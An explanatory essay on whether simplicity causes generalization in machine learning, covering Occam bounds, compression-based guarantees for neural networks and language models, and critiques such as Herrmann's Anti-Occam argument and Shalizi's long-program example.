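# Whether simplicity is what makes machine learning models generalize

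## The disputed claim and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of following one written by a programmer. For example, a program can use photographs of animals that people have labelled to work out a rule for labelling new photographs. Researchers call success on new examples generalization. It needs explaining because many rules that work perfectly on the original examples do terribly on everything else. A popular explanation draws on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that account for the same facts. According to this explanation, learning programs tend to find simple rules, and simple rules tend to predict well.

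Some researchers think this is roughly right, and others think simplicity accompanies generalization without causing it. An online notebook page, *Occam's Razor* (2016), grants that practically everyone prefers simpler theories, but adds that any hope that they are more likely to be true "seems flat-out contradicted by experience". Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a surprising amount comes from people using the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

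### Many rules, the same examples

The economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009), in *Preferring Simplicity*, borrow a question from intelligence tests: continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. Most people double the last number and answer 16. But the formula

f(n) = −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8

also gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1 to 4, and then it gives 7. Nothing in the four numbers counts against 7. Nothing counts against −300 either, since for any fifth number at all there is a polynomial of degree four or less that runs through the first four and then hits it.

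Each of these formulas is a *hypothesis*, a rule that assigns a prediction to every possible input (here, every position in the sequence). A trained model, such as a neural network, is also a single hypothesis, even if it takes millions of numbers to store. The four given numbers are the *training data*. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over others that fit the training data equally well.

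A *prior* expresses the bias as a set of weights, summing to at most one, that the learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. Suppose someone gives doubling a weight of one in ten and the quartic formula a weight of one in a billion. Both fit the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 perfectly, so after seeing them this person still favours doubling by the same factor of a hundred million. The data rule out many other hypotheses, but the preference between these two comes entirely from the prior.

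An examiner picked the numbers in the sequence puzzle, which is unlike most machine learning. Researchers usually assume that examples come at random from a *data-generating distribution*, a process unknown to the learner that produces both the training examples and the new ones. For the animal photographs, this process determines which pictures turn up and which label goes with each.

A learner needs a bias toward some hypotheses over others to do better than chance on unseen data. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small example. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven zeros and ones, and a hypothesis assigns 0 or 1 to each string. The learner sees the right answers for 64 strings. The answer for each of the other 64 could be 0 or 1, so 2⁶⁴ hypotheses, about 20 billion billion, fit the training data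 perfectly. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the unseen strings.

So a learner needs some bias, and nobody in this dispute denies it. Gilboa and Samuelson add that the bias could in principle be something other than simplicity, such as plausibility, a social norm or the amount of computation required. A *simplicity bias* favours hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure, and it can do so without ruling any out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes fitting points on a straight line with a polynomial of very high degree, under a penalty that gets steeper for the higher powers. Countless wiggly curves pass through every point, but the program returns the straight line because it incurs the lowest penalty. If the points had lain on a complicated curve, the program could still have used the higher powers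 to fit it.

### Two things called generalization

*Test error* is the share of wrong predictions on new examples. The *generalization gap* is test error minus the share of wrong predictions on the training examples. People use "generalizes well" to mean either a low test error or a small gap, but a model with a small gap can still have a high test error if it also gets many training examples wrong.

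Suppose a learner receives 1,000 photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin toss, and can choose between only two hypotheses, "always cat" and "always dog". It will pick whichever label came up more often. Since 1,000 tosses seldom split exactly evenly, it will get about 49 percent of the training photographs wrong, compared with 50 percent of new ones. The gap of about one percentage point is excellent, but the predictions are no better than guessing.

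Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, make the same point in general terms: the gap is the difference between two errors, so it doesn't show whether either is low. They also describe a well-known 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard collection of images with random ones. Large neural networks learned the random labels almost perfectly, but their error on new images was necessarily high because random labels have no pattern to learn. The same networks did well on new images when they trained on the real labels.

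| Learner and labels | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed answers, coin-toss labels | about 49% | 50% | about 1 point |
| Large neural network, random labels | near zero | high | large |
| Large neural network, real labels | low | low | small |

The two fixed answers and the neural network differ in *capacity*, which is how flexibly a whole class of hypotheses can fit arbitrary data. Capacity is a property of the class, not of any single hypothesis in it. Two fixed answers can fit hardly any datasets, so their training error is a reliable guide to their test error.

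Test error is training error plus the gap, so a low test error requires both to be small. The theorems that people most often cite in favour of simplicity limit only the gap. They don't guarantee that any hypothesis the learner favours will fit the training data, since that depends on the data. When a model fits its training data perfectly, which researchers call *interpolation*, the training error is zero and the gap equals the test error. This is probably one reason people so easily confuse the two.

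### What counts as simple

The main measure of simplicity in this debate is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write a hypothesis or a dataset in a given code. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts. The first describes the hypothesis, and the second uses the hypothesis to describe the labels. A label to which the hypothesis assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits.

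Writing out 1,000 yes-or-no labels one by one takes 1,000 bits. A hypothesis that gives one answer a 90 percent probability for each label, and is right nine times in ten, can shorten this. Each of the 900 labels it gets right takes 0.15 bits and each of the 100 it gets wrong takes 3.3 bits, for a total of about 469 bits. The hypothesis saves 531 bits, so on this accounting it is worth using if describing it takes fewer bits than that. With only 100 labels it would save about 53 bits, which might be less than the number needed to describe it.

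The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*). A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself. Very few strings can be compressed much, since at most one in 1,024 strings of a given length has a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so researchers use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues run a compression algorithm on the list of a hypothesis's 128 answers, and Wilson uses the size of the compressed file that stores the model.

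Description length also gives a natural prior. A hypothesis that takes L bits to write gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Description length and Kolmogorov complexity both depend on the chosen language, and critics of the razor raise this as a serious objection. In the sequence puzzle, for example, if the language allows only polynomials and a lower degree counts as simpler, the simplest rule that fits 1, 2, 4, 8 is a cubic, which gives 15 as the next number.

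### The Occam thesis

Webb (1996) gave the disputed claim a testable form in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*. Given two plausible classifiers (hypotheses that sort inputs into categories) that perform identically on the training data, the simpler one "is expected to classify correctly more objects outside the training set". Webb called this the *Occam thesis* and tried to discredit it with experiments on decision trees. His wording adapts a 1986 statement by a supporter of the thesis, J. R. Quinlan, who developed the tree-learning program C4.5.

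"Identically" means that the two classifiers give the same answer for every training example. Two classifiers that each get 5 percent wrong, but on different examples, do not qualify. The thesis is only that the simpler classifier usually generalizes better, so a single counterexample does not refute it.

Webb takes "simpler" to mean shorter as written, because learning programs of the time were designed to produce short rules, but he also points out that this definition is odd. One rule might give a positive answer for ages from 20 to 40, and another for ages from 20 to 30 or from 30 to 40. The second takes longer to write but makes exactly the same predictions, so it cannot be less accurate. This report treats the two rules as one hypothesis written in two ways. A defender of the thesis therefore does better to measure the shortest way of writing a hypothesis than the way somebody happened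 to write it.

### What it would take for simplicity to be the cause

The Occam thesis says that simplicity and accuracy tend to go together. This could be true even if simplicity doesn't cause accuracy, since the two could be correlated for other reasons. Many accounts of machine learning make the stronger claim that models predict well *because* learning favours simple ones.

On one long-standing account, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a cause is something that can be changed in order to change its effect. If simplicity is a cause of good prediction, then changing it while holding everything else that matters fixed should change the test error. The main factor to hold fixed is the *match* between bias and data, meaning how strongly the learner's prior favours hypotheses that predict well on the data-generating distribution it faces.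 The rival claim is that once the match is fixed, simplicity makes no further difference.

Correlations in real networks don't reliably show which claim is right. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks and compared some 40 measures of complexity with the generalization gap. They warn that a design choice, such as the number of layers, may lower both a complexity measure and the gap even though the measure has no effect on the gap. As an example, they imagine a measure that depends on a network's depth but is otherwise random. Across all their networks, this measure would score 0.362 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The score drops to 0.11 when they compare only networks that differ in a single design choice and average the results.

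Mingard and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier work on simplicity bias, some of it by members of their own team. Researchers could hardly alter the strength of the bias, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks produced the good predictions. Mingard and colleagues instead used a kind of network whose simplicity bias they could reduce. This is an improvement, but it does not quite separate the two claims, because if the true rule is simple, weakening a learner's bias toward simple rules also worsens its match to the data.

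Simplicity and the match are easy to separate in theory. Suppose we toss a coin once for each of the 128 strings and reverse the answer for every string that got heads. We make the same reversals in the true rule and in every hypothesis the learner has, and leave each hypothesis with the weight it had before. The rules that were short are now almost certainly long, because writing one down means writing down the coin tosses as well. The match is unchanged, and so is the test error, because wherever a prediction flipped, the right answer flipped too.

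Wolpert (1990) took an early position of this sort in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, arguing that coding length and the number of parameters have no direct bearing on accuracy, which depends entirely on what a learner guesses. A defender of simplicity can answer that nobody trains scrambled learners on scrambled data, and that in practice learners match their data by favouring simple rules. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), a study of how neural networks come to favour some functions over others, treats simplicity bias as important but grants that it helps only if the rules behind the data are simple in a similar sense.

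There are four main positions on what simplicity adds to this. Wilson holds that simplicity explains generalization, since a flexible set of hypotheses with a preference for compressible ones comes with provable guarantees. Critics such as Webb reply that the proofs hold for any learner that favours a small set of hypotheses, even complicated ones, so smallness or match explains generalization instead. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world data are mostly simple, so the preference would succeed because of a fact about the data that could have been otherwise. Sterkenburg, in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that a learner has good reason to trade some fit for simplicity even without assuming that the truth is simple, because the trade secures a guarantee that training error is a fair guide to error on new examples.

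## The case that simplicity explains generalization

Quinlan gave an early version of the argument in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986). A decision tree labels an input through a series of tests, where each result leads to another test or to a final label. Many different trees can label every training example correctly. Quinlan thought it sensible to prefer the smaller ones because they are more likely to capture structure in the problem itself. A large enough tree can give every training example its own branch, so its success on those examples is no evidence that it has captured that structure. A tree with four branches that labels a thousand examples correctly is much less likely to have done so by luck.

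A year later, Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth turned this kind of intuition into a theorem in a short paper, *Occam's Razor* (1987). They considered learners that always find a rule that fits the training examples perfectly. The rule may get longer as the number of examples increases, but it must grow more slowly than that number, so with enough data it takes far fewer bits than the labels it reproduces. They proved that such a learner will very probably predict well on new examples from the same source, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

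### Deriving the Occam bound

The proof depends on how likely an inaccurate rule is to fit the training data by luck. If a rule fixed in advance gets 10 percent of new examples wrong, the chance that it gets 100 random training examples all right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In general, a rule with a test error of at least ε fits n examples perfectly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−εn).

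But a learner searches through many rules, and one of them might fit all the training examples by chance. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is called the *union bound*. For a million rules that each have a test error of 10 percent, the sum after 100 examples is about 27, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. After 200 examples it is about 0.0007. Each extra bit of rule length only doubles the number of possible rules, and seven more examples are enough to offset the doubling.

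This version treats all hypotheses alike, so it needs a finite list of them. A more general version, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, uses a prior. Let δ be the total risk of failure we will accept, say 0.01. Each hypothesis gets a share equal to δ times its prior weight. The weights sum to at most one, so the shares sum to at most δ, even with infinitely many hypotheses. As before, a hypothesis of K bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴷ.

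Most hypotheses also make some training errors. For these, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality replaces the first calculation. It limits the chance that a fixed hypothesis has a training error at least t below its test error to e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to the hypothesis's share of the risk gives

e^(−2nt²) = δ · 2⁻ᴷ

Solving for t gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

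test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The bound covers all hypotheses at once, so it covers whichever one the learner picks, however it searches.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and δ is 0.01. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, K ln 2 is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing their sum by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of at most about 0.187. For 100 bits the gap is at most about 0.061, so a 100-bit hypothesis that gets 2 percent of the training examples wrong will get at most about 8 percent of new ones wrong. When the fit is perfect, the first calculation gives a tighter limit on the error rate, (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is about 7 percent for 1,000 bits and 0.7 percent for 100. On a yes-or-no question, neither formula guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss once the hypothesis is longer than about 7,200 bits, which is less than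 a kilobyte.

The proof requires that the training examples be independent draws from the same process as the new ones, and that someone fix the code before seeing the training examples. If the code could be chosen afterward, a learner could find a hypothesis that fits and then give it a one-bit name. Wilson points out that any prior fixed in advance will do, and that the learner doesn't have to use it. A badly chosen prior only makes the limit looser. The critics' objection about small sets of complicated rules is based on this freedom to choose the prior.

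Wilson also answers the objection that description length depends on the choice of language. A program that translates one language into another usually takes a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. This answer works for large datasets, but with only 10,000 yes-or-no examples, adding a one-kilobyte translator to the description would make the guarantee useless.

### The Bayesian argument

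Another argument, popularized among machine learning researchers by the physicist David MacKay in the early 1990s, compares whole families of hypotheses. Suppose someone arranges ten photographs by brightness and wants to predict which ones show daytime scenes. In one family of hypotheses, the photographs brighter than some cutoff show day and the rest do not. The cutoff can fall in 11 places, so this family allows 11 patterns of labels. A more flexible family allows all 1,024 patterns. Within each family, every allowed pattern is equally probable.

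If the labels fit a cutoff, the cutoff family gave them a probability of 1 in 11 and the flexible family gave them 1 in 1,024, so the data favour the cutoff family by 93 to 1. The flexible family also allowed the right pattern, but it spread most of its probability over patterns that didn't occur. If the day and night labels had alternated, the cutoff family would have given them a probability of zero, and the data would have favoured the flexible family. The preference for the less flexible family follows from the rules of probability, without a separate assumption that simple families are more likely to be true.

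The probability that a family gives to the observed data is its *marginal likelihood*. This depends on how the family spreads its probability over possible datasets, which the number of parameters can predict poorly. According to Wilson, Christopher Bishop gets this wrong in a well-known 2006 textbook, in an example where the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate degree over one of high degree. Wilson attributes the result to the prior, which treats all the coefficients alike and so makes wild curves likely when the degree is high. With a prior that makes the higher coefficients likely to be small, the marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of any degree.

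The Bayesian argument is sound, but the advantage comes from concentrating probability on a few patterns, one of which matches the labels, and those patterns don't have to be simple. Eleven arbitrary patterns chosen in advance would have the same 93-to-1 advantage if the labels happened to match one of them.

### Networks that fit their data perfectly

Large neural networks seemed to generalize without being simple. The older theorems use a model's capacity to bound the gap between its training and test error, and a network that can fit random labels has so much capacity that the bound is useless. Mikhail Belkin and Wilson both focus on which of the perfectly fitting hypotheses a network learns, rather than on what it could fit.

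In *Fit without Fear* (2021), Belkin describes choosing the smoothest function that passes through every training point as a "very pure form of Occam's razor". Smoothness here means roughly how little the function bends, which mathematicians measure with a quantity called a norm. The textbook learner accepts a somewhat worse fit in exchange for a simpler function, whereas Belkin's learner must fit the data perfectly and uses simplicity to choose among the functions that do.

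This helps to explain *double descent*, a common pattern in which a network's test error falls as the network gets larger, rises to a peak near the size at which it can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. At the peak, few of the functions the network can represent fit the data, and those tend to be jagged. A larger network can represent many more functions that fit, including smoother ones.

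Wilson argues that none of this is special to neural networks, since a polynomial with a penalty on its higher powers behaves similarly. He compared a quadratic, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial and a penalized degree-15 polynomial on three problems of different complexity, with training sets of many sizes. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two on every problem and at every training set size. He recommends allowing very complicated hypotheses but preferring simple ones.

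Nobody writes such a penalty into a typical neural network, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Wilson attributes it to *flat* parameter settings, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the fit. Flat settings need less precision, so they take fewer bits to write down. In a larger network they also make up a larger share of all the settings that fit, which makes them easier for training to find. He cites 2022 work by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. These networks predicted about as well as normally trained ones, which suggests that much of the preference comes from the network's design and not from the training algorithm. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks appear to have a stronger preference for compressible solutions.

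Smoothness, flatness and description length are different measures, though. The Occam bound applies to a smooth function only if someone has found a way to describe it in few bits.

### Compressing trained networks

Applying the bound to a real network requires an actual short description, which can be any file that reproduces the network. The obvious file, which stores every parameter at 32 bits, is too long to help. A million parameters take 32 million bits, and with 50,000 training images the Occam bound then limits the gap to about 1,500 percent. Researchers call a limit like this *vacuous* because it is no better than guessing.

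In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained the first useful upper limits on test error for networks of practical size. The limit was 96.5 percent for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and they called their bounds "far from tight".

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) did much better in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the Occam bound to learners that output a probability distribution over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. They trained a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into changes to all the network's parameters, then rounded those numbers to a few possible values and encoded the result. For the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the best compressed network took up only 0.38 kilobytes.

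| Image collection | Error from guessing | Limit, prior fixed before training | Limit, prior learned from part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

Wilson quotes the 16.6 percent for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. But Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that the figures in the last column don't explain generalization. To get them, they trained a network on some of the data, used it as the starting point for the code and computed the bound on the rest. Nearly all the learning happened before the bound applied, so the result is close to an ordinary test on held-out examples, which can show that a network generalizes but not why. For the simplicity explanation,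 the relevant CIFAR-10 figure is 58.2 percent.

I find the experiments in which Lotfi and colleagues damaged the data more persuasive than any single number in the table.

Shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 raised the limit to 100 percent however the network was compressed, because no short description fitted the shuffled labels. Shuffling the pixels instead made networks designed for images much harder to compress, and they lost their advantage over plainer networks. Compressibility therefore reflects structure in the data, which a measure of capacity cannot do.

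However, *Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) argues that a tight bound need not identify the cause of generalization. The original networks fit their training data almost perfectly, while the compressed versions make many more training errors, so the bound may mostly measure the quality of the compression. The complexity term also stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how more data changes the problem. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favoured smaller networks, even though larger ones usually predict better.

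### Newer results for language models

Work on language models has since addressed the problem with size. These models predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and their loss is lower when they give the actual token a higher probability. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a typical model with a training loss of about 2, it limits the gap to about 1.8. This guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, which is far from tight but well below the loss of about 11 from random guessing. The limit also improves with size, partly because larger models lose less accuracy when their parameters are rounded.

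This guarantee covers only newly sampled next tokens in contexts that already appear in the training text, not new documents. Finzi and colleagues explain that a guarantee for whole documents would require compressing the models more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades their performance.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter way to describe a language model. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model, trained on real text, determines which of them the student trains on. Anyone with the same starting point and random seed can regenerate the candidates, so a record of the selections is enough to rebuild the student. Each selection takes few bits to record when the two models nearly agree, and the total number of bits doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

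Larger models were simpler under this code. As the number of parameters rose a hundredfold, the number of bits needed to reach a given loss fell. For models with up to billions of parameters, the resulting bounds were tighter than those from rounding every parameter to 4 bits, even assuming that rounding doesn't make the model worse. The bounds also tighten as models and datasets grow together. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass. With further passes, the longer description raised the bound more than the lower training loss reduced it.

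These are the strongest results so far for the simplicity explanation, but they apply to the student, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues also note that larger models compress better partly because rebuilding them uses more computation. A model can therefore have a short description that takes an enormous amount of computation to unpack, which differs from what most people mean by simple.

The tightest recent guarantees are for fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on problems whose answers a program can check. They compressed the adjustment to 3,984 numbers with five possible values each. For mathematics, the adjustment took 7,726 bits to store, and there were 456,285 training problems. With δ = 0.05, the Occam bound then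 limits the gap to about 7.7 percentage points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the full guarantees were 6 to 11 points below the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

The 7,726 bits describe only the adjustment to the original model. The original model counts as part of the code, so its 4 billion parameters add nothing to that total, and the bound does not explain its abilities. The theorem also requires that the code not depend on the training problems, which is hard to verify when the problems are public and the original model may have been trained on them.

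### Whether a short rule fits

The Occam bound puts a tighter limit on the gap between training error and error on new data for short hypotheses than for long ones. A long hypothesis can still predict well, and Lotfi and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The bound also does not guarantee that a short hypothesis exists that fits the training data. If the labels of 10,000 examples come from coin tosses, every hypothesis has a test error of 50 percent. Since the gap between training and test error is at most 0.187, with 99 percent confidence, every hypothesis of up to 1,000 bits then gets at least 31 percent of the training labels wrong.

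To explain why machine learning works, supporters of simplicity therefore need both the theorem and the empirical fact that short hypotheses fit the data people want to predict. Goldblum and colleagues argue that they usually do.

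## The objection that small sets of hypotheses, not simple ones, do the work

Critics accept the Occam bound but say that short hypotheses get a tighter guarantee only because there are few of them, and that any equally small set of hypotheses would get the same guarantee.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised this objection in 1978, nine years before Blumer and his colleagues proved their theorem. He wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility", and argued that a learner only has to restrict itself to a suitable set of hypotheses and that the simplicity of that set is incidental. The Oxford physicists Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis quote this line in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025) and point out that Blumer and his colleagues were building on Pearl's paper.

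### Where simplicity enters the proof

Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani prove the theorem in two steps in a textbook chapter also called *Occam's Razor*. The first step applies the union bound to a finite set of hypotheses. Only the second step uses length. There are fewer than 2ᴷ⁺¹ strings of at most K bits, so the short hypotheses form a small set.

The second step is optional. Suppose someone fixes 2¹⁰⁰ rules before seeing any data and gives each a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Each rule might take a gigabyte to write down, but with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is still at most 0.061 for every rule. This is the same bound as for a 100-bit hypothesis, because the formula depends on a rule's prior weight, not its length.

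People have drawn opposite conclusions from this proof. Kearns and Vazirani treat the size of the set as just another measure of succinctness, since a typical member of a small set can have a short name, and they call the theorem a formal justification of Occam's principle in a restricted setting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), thinks such a theorem comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of the razor. He also likes that the learner only has to decide which hypotheses to consider, without weighting them. Critics object to this freedom. Webb cites two earlier papers, by Cullen Schaffer and by Berkman and Sandholm, which argue that such proofs equally support a preference for complex classifiers.

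### Shalizi's long programs

The statistician Cosma Shalizi gave a concrete example in a notebook entry, *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). Number all possible classification rules in some fixed order, for instance by listing the programs that compute them, shortest first. Then discard every rule except those whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples, n. The serial numbers, and with them the programs, get large very quickly:

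| m | Serial number | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | about 4 bits |
| 3 | about 7.6 trillion | about 43 bits |
| 5 | a number with 2,185 digits | about 0.9 kilobytes |
| 7 | a number with 695,975 digits | about 290 kilobytes |
| 11 | a number with some 297 billion digits | about 123 gigabytes |

From m = 19 onward, a program written out in full would not fit on all the world's computers combined.

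With 1,000 examples there are 168 such primes, so 168 rules remain. A rule that gets at least 1 percent of new examples wrong has a chance of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, of getting 1,000 random examples all right. By the union bound, the chance that any such rule among the 168 does so is at most about 0.7 percent. More generally, there are roughly n/ln n primes up to n, so the chance that a rule with an error rate of q or more fits everything is at most about

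n(1 − q)ⁿ / ln n

This approaches zero as n grows, however small q is. Shalizi notes that a random set of numbers with the same density would work as well as the primes.

He concludes that the guarantee holds for short rules because there are few of them. A learner that considered only complicated rules of one particular kind would get the same guarantee, because there would be few of those too.

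The problem with the example is that the rule for m = 11 has low Kolmogorov complexity, even though it takes 123 gigabytes to write out. "Rule number 11^(11^11)" identifies it completely, and a short program could count through the list until it got there, given enough time. Gabriel Leuenberger (2024), in *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*, asked a mailing list about a related argument by the philosopher Daniel Herrmann. Ming Li, who co-wrote the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, made a similar point in reply. He said he wasn't sure what the argument was, but if it favoured a few "complex" hypotheses, their Kolmogorov complexity had to be low because there were not many of them.

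Li's reply works for Shalizi's rules, including the version with random numbers, because m never exceeds n and so takes few bits to write. But it doesn't work for every small set. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and someone makes 2¹⁰⁰ rules by tossing a coin for each rule's answer to each input. Almost none of these rules has a program much shorter than a million bits, yet the limit of 0.061 applies to all of them. Anyone with a list of the rules could name one in 100 bits, but no ordinary programming language includes that list. A defender could add the list to the language, but then calling a rule simple would only mean that it is on the list.

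Li's own research contains an example of a huge hypothesis with a strong guarantee. In *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, Li, John Tromp and Paul Vitányi measure how many bits it would take to describe the learner's hypothesis to someone who already knew the true rule. They apply this to a laboratory that reconstructs a DNA sequence of 3 billion letters from random fragments of 500 letters. The laboratory's program merges overlapping fragments and may return a sequence about twice as long as the true one. But it can only join pieces of the true sequence, which leaves relatively few possible results. Someone with the true sequence could specify the result by giving the positions of certain fragments and how they join. Measured this way, the laboratory needs only about a seventh as many fragments for the same guarantee. The saving comes from counting the possible results more carefully, though Li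 and his co-authors present it as a sharper form of Occam's razor.

Shalizi also objects that the razor is about truth, while these theorems are about prediction. A model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one if the correct one needs too much data to fit. He doesn't reject the razor altogether. In his notebook page *Occam's Razor*, he favours a different defence by the philosopher Kevin Kelly, who argues that people reach the truth faster if they stick to the simplest theory compatible with the evidence.

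### Herrmann's Anti-Occam algorithm

Herrmann turned the objection into a rival theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). PAC stands for *probably approximately correct*, a standard of successful learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner meets the standard for a class of rules if it very probably returns a hypothesis with a low test error, whichever rule in the class is true and whatever the distribution of inputs. For the learner to be efficient, neither its running time nor the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

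Blumer and his colleagues had proved that every *Occam algorithm* is an efficient PAC learner. Let ℓ be the length of the true rule in bits. Given n examples, an Occam algorithm quickly finds a hypothesis that fits all of them and is no longer than

ℓᶜ · nᵅ

where c is at least 1, and α is at least 0 but less than 1. For example, take ℓ = 10, c = 1 and α = ½. With 10,000 examples the hypothesis may be up to 1,000 bits long, and its test error is at most about 7 percent. With a million examples it may be up to 10,000 bits long, but the limit on its error falls to about 0.7 percent. A table that merely stores the examples doesn't qualify, because it grows in step with n.

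Limiting the length of hypotheses also limits how many the algorithm can choose from, and the proof uses only that number. If all inputs have the same length, there are finitely many yes-or-no rules, so Herrmann defined an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that chooses from an equally large set of the most complex ones. It needs the same number of examples as the original. If the original theorem justifies preferring simple hypotheses, then Herrmann's justifies preferring complex ones. Since these conclusions contradict each other, he argues that the usual interpretation is wrong.

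A learner also needs its set to contain a hypothesis that fits. Nobody can check in advance whether the set includes the true rule, because the learner is still trying to find that rule. According to Herrmann, the standard argument therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the set contains a hypothesis similar enough to the true rule to fit the examples. He thinks the argument depends mostly on this assumption. If the assumption held strongly enough, even a random selection of hypotheses would contain a good one.

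### Is "most complex" well defined?

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the Anti-Occam algorithm may have no most complex hypotheses to consider. In Webb's pair of equivalent age rules, the second is longer only because it splits one range into two, and further splits would make it longer still, so a rule need not have a longest wording. Ranking rules by their shortest wording would solve this in principle, but for some kinds of rule nobody knows a fast way to find that wording.

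Shalizi sympathizes with much of the reply but doubts that this part is fair. He thinks Anti-Occam algorithms are well defined once someone has chosen a representation, a way of writing the rules down. They depend on that choice, but he points out that the original Occam algorithms do too.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that Occam algorithms depend on the representation. They consider this unavoidable, because whether a learner can find a rule may depend on how it writes rules down. For example, the rule "A and B, or C and D, or E and F" can be rewritten as eight conditions that must all hold, the first being "A or C or E". The second version is four times as long, but a fast algorithm can find rules of that form that fit a set of examples. Nobody has found a fast algorithm that always does this for the shorter form, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

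Their best argument against the Anti-Occam algorithm is that a learner can be sure of including the true rule in a small set if it knows an upper limit on the rule's length, but not if it knows only a lower limit. With inputs of 20 bits, there are about a million possible inputs and about 2^1,000,000 yes-or-no rules. If a learner knows that the true rule takes at most 100 bits, it can consider every rule up to that length, and about 750 examples guarantee a test error below 10 percent with 99 percent confidence. If it knows only that the true rule takes more than 100 bits, it must consider almost all the rules. The same calculation then gives about 7.3 million examples, which is seven times the number of possible inputs.

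This is a real advantage of favouring short rules, but it comes from counting, as the critics said it would.

### Raising the limit step by step

Keinath-Esmail and Louis also deny that Occam algorithms need a similarity assumption, because the limit ℓᶜ · nᵅ is never less than ℓ, so the true rule is always in the set. This is correct, but it helps only if ℓ is fairly small. If the true rule is a million bits long, the set is so large that guaranteeing a test error below 10 percent requires about 7 million examples.

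A learner usually doesn't know ℓ either. Keinath-Esmail and Louis suggest starting with a low limit on length and raising it until the set includes the true rule. Length can't be negative and there are finitely many rules of each length, so this procedure eventually reaches any rule the language can express. A higher limit weakens the guarantee, but the learner doesn't need to know anything about the rule beforehand.

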